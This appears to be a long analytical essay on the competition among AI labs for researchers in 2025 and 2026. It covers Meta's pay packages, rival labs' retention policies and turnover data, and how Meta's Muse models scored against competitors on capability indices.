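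Given this uncertainty, when several companies bid for the same researcher, the winner tends to be the one that most overestimated the researcher's value, a problem economists call the winner's curse. The problem is worse when the current employer is also bidding, because it knows more about the person's work. If it declines to match an offer, the new company may have overlooked something. Apple's failure to match Pang's offer is only weak evidence that Meta did so, since paying one engineer far more than nearly every senior executive would have upset Apple's pay structure, however good the engineer.

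Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* finds the nearest parallels to Meta's offers in sport, finance and film. The baseball player Shohei Ohtani signed for $700 million over ten years, and the quarterback Patrick Mahomes for $450 million over about as long. Deitke's yearly average falls between theirs. The contracts are less comparable than the amounts. A team owns the rights to an athlete for the length of a contract, and everyone can watch the athlete play. A researcher in California can usually leave for a competitor at any time, which is why Meta put so much of the money into shares that vest later.

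The packages were small compared with Meta's other spending. Deitke's $250 million was slightly more than one day of the company's operating income in the second quarter of 2025. If Meta had hired all 50 people Zuckerberg reportedly wanted at Deitke's average annual pay, which it almost certainly did not, the cost would have been about $3.1 billion a year, or 4.5% of that year's capital spending. Because much of the pay was in shares, the cash cost was lower than the totals, though the shares slightly diluted Meta's other shareholders. Issuing $250 million of new shares at the company's market value of $1.8 trillion would have increased the number outstanding by about 0.014%.

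The best argument for what Zuckerberg did is that a company that has decided to spend $69 billion in a year on data centres and other equipment can afford an extra few per cent for people who might use the equipment well, since using it badly would waste an enormous amount of money. This argument depends on the equipment spending being right, because hiring researchers would not correct a mistaken decision to build the data centres. Much of the equipment also served Meta's advertising systems, which did not need these recruits.

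### Long contracts and automated research

Meta's packages ran for four years or more, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over much of the recruits' work before those packages end. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose its automated researchers alone over the best human team in the world.

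If that happened at the end of 2027, Deitke's contract would have about a year and a half left. On the schedule described above, Meta would still owe him around $77 million of the $250 million. A six-year contract like the one Tulloch first declined would have about three fifths of its term left. Meta would have promised large payments for years in which it no longer needed the work.

The years before that point may be worth more than usual, depending on how AI and human researchers combine. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's assessment that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Tadepalli's formula, with compute held constant, that speed-up requires 2.6 times as much research labour. The value of an additional researcher rises by 70% if AI multiplies what each person can do, so that one researcher with good judgement directs many automated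 assistants, but falls by about 35% if AI systems act as extra researchers alongside the humans. In late 2026, people still supplied some of the judgement about which experiments to run, which favours the first possibility. That would change as AI systems came to choose experiments better than people.

The forecast is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half, because companies have a strong incentive to give more chips to researchers who become more productive, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. If so, automation has progressed less than Lifland and colleagues believe, and human researchers will stay valuable for longer.

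Meta could not have known any of this in the summer of 2025. As late as August 2026, the most bullish of the forecasters gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. But Zuckerberg already believed that superintelligence was in sight, which gave him good reason to pay heavily for a researcher's next two years and little reason to care about the sixth year. A contract that delivers 40% of its value in the first year fits that belief, although Deitke's bargaining position would explain it equally well.

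If Meta automated AI research first, its researchers might become unnecessary just as their unvested shares became extremely valuable. They would then receive those shares only if Meta kept employing them or if unpublished terms in their contracts provided for it. If a competitor got there first, Meta's shares might fall and the later years of the packages could be worth little. Researchers who accepted mostly shares were therefore betting that Meta would win, while those who took more of the money in the first year had less at stake.

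## How rival labs kept or lost their researchers

Everyone Meta tried to hire already had a job, usually at a company that could afford a raise to keep them. Whether that company should offer one depended on how much the researcher was worth to it and to Meta, and on how colleagues would react.

### How a bidding contest works

*Equilibrium Wage Dispersion with Worker and Employer Heterogeneity* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2002) models a labour market in which an employer can make a counteroffer when another company tries to hire its staff. The two companies bid against each other, as in an ordinary auction, until the one that values the worker less drops out, so the price depends on what the worker is worth to that company. Suppose a researcher will be worth $40 million to OpenAI over the length of a contract and $60 million to Meta. OpenAI will bid no more than $40 million, so Meta can hire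 the researcher for just over that and gain almost $20 million.

A failed raid can still be expensive for the current employer. If Meta valued the same researcher at $30 million, OpenAI would keep them but would have to pay about $30 million to someone who might have been content with $10 million the week before.

Matching an offer costs even more if colleagues hear about the raise and have to be given raises too. If those raises total $20 million, the most OpenAI can sensibly pay the researcher falls from $40 million to $20 million, and Meta can hire the researcher for just over $20 million. Rivals can therefore hire the best people for less from an employer that cares about equal pay.

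Many researchers would also accept less money to stay where they are. If the researcher is worth v to the current employer, matching would cost s in raises for others, and the researcher would give up m in pay to stay, then Meta has to offer more than

v − s + m

With v at $40 million, s at $20 million and m at $15 million, that comes to $35 million. If m were above $40 million, hiring the researcher would cost Meta more than the $60 million it expected to gain.

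An employer may also raise its limit to keep a researcher away from a competitor. 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese analysis of AI pay, that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival took the person. If the researcher's move to Meta would cost OpenAI another $10 million by reducing its lead, OpenAI's limit in the example rises from $20 million to $30 million. Two labs that bid this way can push a researcher's pay above what the research itself would justify.

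### OpenAI's counteroffers

At the end of June 2025, after four senior OpenAI researchers had left for Meta within a week, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff on Slack that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Quartz, citing WIRED. Chen wrote that he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to employees with offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay and looking for creative ways to reward its best people.

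OpenAI was about to give its staff a week off to rest, and one of its leaders warned that Meta would use the break to press people into deciding quickly and alone. The leaders asked employees to get in touch if Meta contacted them and reminded them that they did not have to accept "ridiculous exploding offers" on the spot. An exploding offer expires quickly, so the current employer may not have time to make a counteroffer. For example, a researcher earning $10 million might accept $15 million from Meta without learning that OpenAI would have paid $20 million.

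Chen wrote that he would not keep people by being unfair to their colleagues, a limit that The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* also notes. Fairness to colleagues is the s in the formula, and OpenAI's largest response that summer was to cover much of it in advance by raising pay for a third of the company.

Altman announced the raise in August, just before GPT-5 launched, as a "special one-time award" prompted by "movement in the market". It went to about 1,000 researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, according to TechBriefly (2025). Top researchers would receive a few million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands on average, in quarterly instalments over two years. They could take the money in cash, OpenAI stock or a mix of the two. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*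 reported that Altman also planned further pay increases.

A researcher awarded a $5 million bonus by OpenAI would get $625,000 a quarter, or $2.5 million a year. That is 4% of Matt Deitke's reported yearly average at Meta, so OpenAI cannot have expected the bonus to win a bidding contest for anyone Meta badly wanted. It probably did more to keep the hundreds of employees who had read about Zuckerberg's offers but would never hear from him, and whom other labs might try to hire at ordinary pay. The quarterly payments also gave these employees a reason to stay until mid-2027, assuming that those who left early forfeited the remaining payments.

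The bonuses came on top of large stock awards. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). That averages $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees and equals 46.2% of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The average for 18 large technology companies before they went public was about 6% of revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Google's figure was 14.6% and Facebook's was 5.9%.

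The comparison with revenue makes the spending look more reckless than it was, because the cost falls mainly on existing owners through dilution, as with Meta's share packages. At the $830 billion valuation Fore gives, $6 billion is about 0.7% of OpenAI. Investors who expect the company to keep growing will hardly notice a loss of that size, but the arrangement depends on them continuing to expect growth. If the valuation halved, OpenAI would have to issue twice as many shares to pay people the same amount.

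OpenAI also changed when new employees receive their shares. Technology companies usually impose a "cliff", a period at the start of the job, typically twelve months, during which no shares vest. Someone who leaves or loses the job in that period gets no shares. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change over the summer. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that the aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

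An OpenAI employee who leaves after five months now keeps about $417,000 of a $4 million share grant that vests evenly over four years, instead of nothing. The change makes it easier to leave OpenAI as well as to join it, so it is more a recruiting measure than a retention measure. OpenAI had already halved the vesting cliff before Llama 4's failure led Zuckerberg to start recruiting researchers, which suggests that it was worried about competition for staff even then.

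### Who refused Meta, and why

Chen said on a podcast in December 2025 that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of those approached had refused (Roytburg, 2025, *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*). On the same podcast, he admitted copying Zuckerberg's tactic of bringing soup to recruits.

Chen thinks researchers stayed because they believed in OpenAI's direction and its chances of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said he had not heard anyone, even those with offers from Meta, predict that Meta would build it first. Chen had an interest in giving this account, and his direct reports are a poor sample of OpenAI's researchers because senior managers tend to have the most shares and influence to lose. But his explanation matches the Journal's finding that researchers who turned Meta down thought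 OpenAI was closer to AGI.

A researcher who believes OpenAI will reach superintelligence first has reason to expect its shares to rise. If they expect the shares to triple, they could expect to gain financially by turning down a larger package at Meta, even if they feel no loyalty to OpenAI. Similarly, workers in Postel-Vinay and Robin's model accept lower pay from a more productive employer because they expect it to be able to match better offers later. So refusing $100 million does not show that a researcher put the mission ahead of the money.

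### Why Anthropic would not match

Anthropic refused to make individual counteroffers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the policy on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025 (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). Anthropic assigns each recruit a level that determines pay, he said, and "we don't negotiate that level, because we think it's unfair" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He had told all staff on Slack that the company would not compromise its principles of fairness to respond to an outside offer. Amodei argued that if Zuckerberg threw a dart at a board and hit one employee's name, that person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

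*Raids and Offer-Matching*, a 1986 paper by the economist Edward Lazear, gives outside offers more weight than Amodei did. A company that tries to hire someone has often learned something about that person's ability, and other employers may reasonably think less of workers whom nobody tries to hire. Amodei, in effect, claimed that one could learn very little from Meta's offers about which of his employees were better. He was in a good position to judge, since Anthropic could watch its researchers work. But Zuckerberg was working from his own list of candidates, not choosing names at random.

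Refusing to match offers has another advantage, which Amodei did not mention. When employers match, the surest way to get a raise is to find an outside offer, and some employees who look for one will leave. An employer that never matches removes that incentive but loses anyone who receives a much better offer. Robin and Postel-Vinay (2002) worked out conditions under which every employer in a market would match, or none would. When neither set of conditions held, they thought the market could plausibly split, with good jobs at productive companies that match and bad jobs at unproductive ones that do not. Anthropic does not fit this pattern, because it was one of the most successful companies in the industry but would not match.

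Anthropic's leaders do not seem to have thought their researchers were worth less than Meta was offering. Co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that the offers were real and called them fairly cheap compared with the value such people create, according to 宁. If Mann was right, Anthropic must have declined to match the offers because of the effect on everyone else's pay and because it was confident that most people would stay anyway.

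Most Anthropic researchers stayed, according to Amodei. He said that Meta had hired fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, "not for lack of trying", and that some employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg, as Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* reports. He called the episode a "unifying moment". Zuckerberg's June memo partly supports his account, since it listed one recruit from Anthropic and seven from OpenAI, though OpenAI had more people to lose.

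Anthropic's growth then made its staff much more expensive to hire away. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Leaving aside dilution, an engineer who received $2 million in shares at a tenth of that valuation would now have shares worth $20 million, and a competitor would have to replace whatever part had not yet vested. The rise in valuation had the same effect as a counteroffer of that size, without Anthropic having to pay for or negotiate one. Nobody could be sure of that rise in July 2025, so some of the credit for the policy belongs to luck or to good judgement about the business.

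### Google DeepMind and non-compete clauses

Google had begun trying to keep its researchers before Meta's campaign. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google DeepMind had given AI researchers share grants outside the usual annual cycle and had shortened the vesting period on some packages from four years to three. A shorter period raises each year's pay, but researchers also run out of unvested shares sooner and then have less financial reason to stay unless Google makes another grant.

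In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, Google could also use non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for a set time. English courts will enforce such a clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and kept paying them during that time.

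In the bidding example, a non-compete reduces what the researcher is worth to Meta. Suppose half of the $60 million comes from knowledge of current methods, which will be out of date in a year. After a year's wait, the researcher is worth $30 million to Meta. An employer willing to pay $40 million will keep the researcher, but one that will pay only $20 million because it would also have to give colleagues raises will still lose them. The clause makes the researcher miss a year of work in a field that changes monthly, and people who know this may be reluctant to join DeepMind.

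California has refused to enforce almost all noncompete clauses since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many of Google's AI researchers are based there. An employer in California can still sue over trade secrets, as Apple has done. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Such a lawsuit may make recruiters more careful, but it does not stop anyone from changing jobs.

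DeepMind also tried to keep its knowledge in the company by publishing less. In the spring of 2025 it introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The embargo may also have made it harder for competitors to identify DeepMind's newer researchers, since papers are one of the main ways outsiders learn who does good work. But many of DeepMind's researchers had come from universities and wanted to publish. Tom Hurd, who founded the data company Zeki, told Nolan that the lab's position in the talent market worsened at about the same time as the rules tightened. The rules may not have been the cause, because Google was also redirecting DeepMind towards its Gemini products in the same period.

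Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Google can match the cash, but it cannot easily match the potential gains on those shares, because its parent company, Alphabet, is already one of the most valuable companies in the world and its stock is very unlikely to rise tenfold.

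In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team over from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced he was going to Anthropic.

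Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August after 27 years at the company to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. Google tried hard to persuade them to stay, then planned to invest in the new company and supply it with computing power, according to 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. The group had said that making any fundamental change at a large company means overcoming a great deal of inertia. A counteroffer can do little about that, and it can't easily match what investors will pay for a famous founder. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round at a $5.1 billion valuation. A founder who kept a fifth of such a company would have about $1 billion on paper.

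### Measuring who stayed

Individual departures make news because the people are famous, but they are weak evidence of whether a lab is losing staff faster than it used to. The most widely quoted retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which published its 2025 State of Talent Report shortly before Meta's campaign. It found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees for two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune describes these as rates for people hired over the previous two years, but according to SignalFire's own wording, copied in *#2 AI Labs*, they are the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year.

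The figures therefore describe people who joined by about early 2023, when Anthropic was a small company and most of its employees had chosen it over better-known ones. They cannot show how the much larger staff of 2025 would respond to Zuckerberg's recruiting. The differences are also smaller per year. Keeping 80% of staff over two years means losing about 11% a year, and keeping 67% means losing about 18%.

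SignalFire also counted moves between labs. For each person who left Anthropic for DeepMind, 10.6 went the other way, and the equivalent figure for OpenAI was 8.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*. A larger company has more people who might leave, so the count doesn't support SignalFire's statement, repeated by Fortune, that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, a ratio of 8.2 would mean that each of them was about 2.7 times as likely to make the move, which would still put Anthropic well ahead. SignalFire invests in start-ups, and a report in which a young company beats Google and Meta at keeping staff suits its business, though this is no reason to think that it miscounted.

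Zeki, which sells data instead of investing in companies, has newer figures. It used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan notes that the method may miss some people.

| Company | SignalFire: share still there after two years | Zeki: people hired for each one who left | Zeki: yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
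|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so the fall is large. But the ratio mixes two things, how fast people leave and how fast the company hires. If staff grow by a fraction g in a year and the company hires R people for each one who leaves, then the number leaving, as a fraction of staff at the start of the year, is

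d = g / (R − 1)

For Anthropic this gives 1.52 / 21, or about 7%, and for OpenAI 0.97 / 4.7, or about 21%. These estimates are rough because Zeki's growth rates are averages over several years and its ratios are for 2025 alone, but they are close to the annual losses implied by SignalFire's older data. Anthropic's ratio is almost four times OpenAI's. Much of that gap comes from Anthropic's faster hiring, but its people also seem to have left at a lower rate.

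DeepMind gained specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images, although Nolan describes Zeki's results as showing a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2% of those who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, but two people joined for every one who left. At that ratio, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 joiners would include about 31. DeepMind may still have lost experience. The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, had 29 authors, and Nolan reports that 13 have left. That is about 11% a year, close to DeepMind's ordinary rate of loss in SignalFire's data.

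Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta was still hiring from DeepMind a year after its spree, but Anthropic hired more people, with no reported nine-figure offers.

宁 gives quite different figures from another source, People in AI. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a ratio of about one to one, whereas Zeki found three to one. People in AI counted only research scientists, while Zeki also included many kinds of engineer, so Meta may have been adding engineers while the number of research scientists barely changed. The two sources may also cover different twelve-month periods.

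The same article reports that the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, which rapid hiring alone can explain. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in the year, so at least 60% of them must have joined within the past twelve months. If staff grow steadily at that rate and nobody leaves, the median tenure is about 0.76 years. The reported figure is therefore not evidence for the article's suggestion that high pay goes with high turnover.

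### Pay and retention in late 2026

Pay was rising before Meta's campaign and kept rising afterwards, but Meta's offers clearly accelerated the increase. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how rivals responded by hiring from Meta and from each other, which drove up pay across the field. OpenAI's bonuses came within weeks of the first departures, and Altman cited the market when he announced them. But by then Google had already paid $2 billion for Shazeer's team, and OpenAI had shortened its vesting cliff. Meta was still bidding in 2026, so it is not yet possible to tell whether pay would fall if it stopped.

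By the summer of 2026, shares mattered more than signing bonuses. Axios reported that some researchers wanted to own part of Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. Anthropic was preparing to do so in July. OpenAI filed its own papers in June but moved its target from September 2026 to 2027, according to PitchBook (2026). The delay gives staff who want to be present for the listing a reason to stay longer, but it also gives those who need cash sooner a reason to move to a company that is already public, such as Meta.

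Anthropic had refused to compete on individual pay, but The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* now describes it as the best payer in the industry. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new employees coming for the money instead of the mission. Anthropic's fixed levels had prevented very unequal pay but hadn't kept overall pay low. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), all candidates go through a culture interview that asks about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. The question may discourage people who dislike being asked, but it is otherwise a weak test because a candidate who cares only about the shares has the strongest reason to give the answer Anthropic wants.

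Chinese labs faced similar pressure, though Meta was not the main bidder. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said keeping his team stable was the one interest he could not compromise on. 万 writes that he offers share options, sets no performance targets and leaves researchers about half the day to explore their own ideas. DeepSeek has still lost several of its main researchers, including Guo Daya, a lead author of the R1 paper, who joined ByteDance for a rumoured total of nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million). DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model lists almost 300 authors, including ten core researchers marked as departed. That is a small fraction, but losing a few people who know the whole system can set a lab back more than losing many others.

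Founders also left despite the money. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year. She said the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

Pay at this level depends on the companies' other spending. 宁 writes that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, over 70% more than the year before, and that Amazon's spending was about to exceed the cash its operations brought in. 宁 expects researchers' pay to fall if that spending shrinks while borrowing becomes harder. Some researchers told Axios that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, which gives them a reason to take the best offer now.

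## What the hires brought Meta

Most of the researchers Meta recruited in the summer of 2025 started work in July. Their division released its first model in April 2026, after another reorganisation, about 600 job cuts and the departure of the scientist who had founded Meta's AI research.

### Reorganisations and departures

In August 2025 Wang told staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that MSL would split into four groups. TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), which took in many of the star recruits, would train the large models under Wang. FAIR would continue long-term research, a group under Friedman would turn research into products, and a fourth group would run the chips and software that the others depended on. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth reorganisation of its AI work in six months.

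The Wall Street Journal reported that week that Meta had stopped hiring in the division after taking on more than 50 researchers and engineers. Meta called this ordinary planning. Zuckerberg had reportedly wanted about 50 people, so the freeze may only mean that Meta had reached his target.

WIRED reported at the end of August that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Losing two people out of 50 in two months works out to about 22% a year, close to the roughly 20% that SignalFire's figures imply for Meta's staff in general, though two people are too few to establish a rate. The early departures were embarrassing, but they did not show that the new division was losing people unusually fast.

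In October Wang cut about 600 of MSL's several thousand jobs, as Axios first reported. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure group, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang argued that a smaller organisation would make decisions faster and give each person more responsibility. The cuts made room for the new group, and most of the people who lost their jobs had presumably been at Meta before the hiring spree.

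Yann LeCun, who set up FAIR in 2013 and shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, announced in November that he was leaving to found a company. He had been reporting to Wang since the summer's changes. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and his company would work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had a quarrel with the new management, but his claim about the benchmarks fits what happened on LMArena.

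Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple for a reported $200 million or more, left for OpenAI in early 2026 after about seven months, according to The Information. Andrew Tulloch stayed slightly longer. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported in September that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched a new family of open-source models and an assistant, both called Muse. If Tulloch's terms resembled the six-year offer he first refused, and the shares vested evenly, he left with about 15% of them.

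| Recruit | Previous employer | Joined Meta | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishabh Agarwal | Google DeepMind | Spring 2025 | August 2025 | Periodic Labs, a start-up |
| Ethan Knight | xAI | Summer 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Avi Verma | OpenAI | Summer 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | July 2025 | Early 2026 | OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | October 2025 | September 2026 | Not announced |
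| Staff of Virtue AI | Virtue AI | June 2026 | By October 2026 | Dismissed |

None of these people was among the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June. This list of departures is probably incomplete, because Meta doesn't announce most of them and reporters follow the people they have heard of.

The last row shows a different kind of failure. Meta dismissed the people it had hired from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, after about three months (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). Stone, the Meta spokesman, blamed a clash of working styles and told Semafor that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

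Wang was still chief AI officer in July 2026, when Meta released an update to its Muse Spark model (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). But by then Zuckerberg had set up a second AI unit, under the Meta executive Maher Saba, to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving the models. Fortune (2026) noted that many people read this as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on Wang.

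Meta also kept recruiting. Luke Metz joined MSL in August 2026, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He had co-founded Thinking Machines and had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year. Because he worked for all three companies within a year, he can't have finished much at any of them, though he may have carried a good deal of knowledge between them.

### Muse Spark

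MSL released Muse Spark, its first model, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described it as small and fast by design, the first of a series in which each model would test the methods for a larger one. Muse Spark was a reasoning model, which Meta did not have when the recruits arrived.

The model was also closed. People could use it through Meta's apps, and selected partners could build on it, but nobody could download it. Artificial Analysis (2026) called it Meta's first frontier model without open weights. With the new team's first model, Meta ended the policy that had made Llama popular with developers, at least for its best models. The open-source family that Albergotti mentions came five months later.

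Meta's researchers said they had rebuilt their entire pre-training process in nine months, changing the network's design, the way training adjusts it and the choice of data. They measured the improvement on a series of small models. By Meta's account, the new recipe matched the performance of Llama 4 Maverick's with less than a tenth of the compute. Efficiency gains measured on small models do not always carry over to large ones, but a tenfold gain could shrink considerably and still be large.

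Reinforcement learning is harder to control than pre-training because the model's behaviour changes the examples it learns from, and runs can collapse. Meta's researchers tracked pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in sixteen attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, pass@16 would be 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A model can raise its pass@1 by settling on one approach and never finding the others, but then pass@16 stalls or falls. Both rose steadily during Muse Spark's training, which suggests that the model became more reliable without narrowing its range of approaches.

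The training also penalised long reasoning, since Meta pays for every token that billions of users generate. On competition mathematics, the model at first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens. Its reasoning later lengthened again, and its scores rose further. The finished model used 58 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

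Meta admitted in its launch post that Muse Spark was still weak at programming and at long tasks in which a model works on its own. It trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on one test of work in a computer terminal. That was a serious gap in 2026, when much of the demand for the best models came from programmers.

### Distance from the leaders

Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark by early September, then two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. LabIndex, a site that collects model statistics, lists Muse Spark's launch score on Artificial Analysis' combined index as 52, fourth in the world. Scores for later models appear in OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) and Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

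| Meta model | Released | Score | Highest rival score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, preview version | September 2026 | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| Muse Wonder, on the index as revised in late October | October 2026 | 44 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 14 |

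The scores in different rows are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index as models master them. By August the original Muse Spark had dropped from 52 to 43, though the model itself had not changed. Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 62 to 37 in the same way, according to *Muse Spark 1.3*, Artificial Analysis' running page on the model. Changes in grading also affect the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a better AI model to check answers in August, Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the largest increase of any model. Most models moved by less than one point.

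Meta's scores rose quickly within a single version of the index. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53 after the regrading, 1.2 scored 57, and the generally available release of 1.3 scored 61, a rise of 8 points in about two months. Artificial Analysis titled its September article "Meta reaches the frontier". At that point, only Anthropic's models scored higher than the preview release of 1.3. The generally available release cost $0.55 per index task, the lowest known cost of any model that scored 59 or more.

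Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October. It drew 60% of the new index from tests with private questions or withheld answers, and added harder tests of programming and scientific work. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. In two weeks, Meta's model had gone from 2 points behind the leader to at least 8.

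Harder tests widen the gaps between models, but that alone wouldn't change their order. On the old index Muse Wonder Full was 3 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and on the new one it was at least 7 behind. Perhaps Meta had tuned its models to well-known public tests, as critics had accused it of doing with Llama 4. But the change in subject matter could also account for much of the reversal, because the new index gives a quarter of its weight to science, and GPT-6 Astra had the best score on both science tests. Muse Wonder Full did come first on a test of working with PDF documents, a staple of private-sector work, where it completed 33% of the tasks perfectly.

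Meta did best with small models. On 9 November it released Muse Ember, which scored 36 on the revised index, level with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put its cost at $0.14 a task, about a third of Haiku's. A cheap model suits Meta well because the company serves billions of people free of charge. Anyone paying for the strongest model had little reason to choose Meta's. Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95 a task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

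On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Llama 4 Maverick scored 132 and the first Muse Spark scored 154, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Muse Spark therefore scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

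When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, which METR measures by how long they would take a skilled person. At that rate, Muse Spark, which scored 22 points above Maverick, could complete tasks about 21 times as long. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief*, 20 points above Muse Spark, which corresponds to tasks 16 times as long. This gap overstates how far behind Meta was by then, because it compares a small model from April with a large one from November. Muse Wonder would have come closer.

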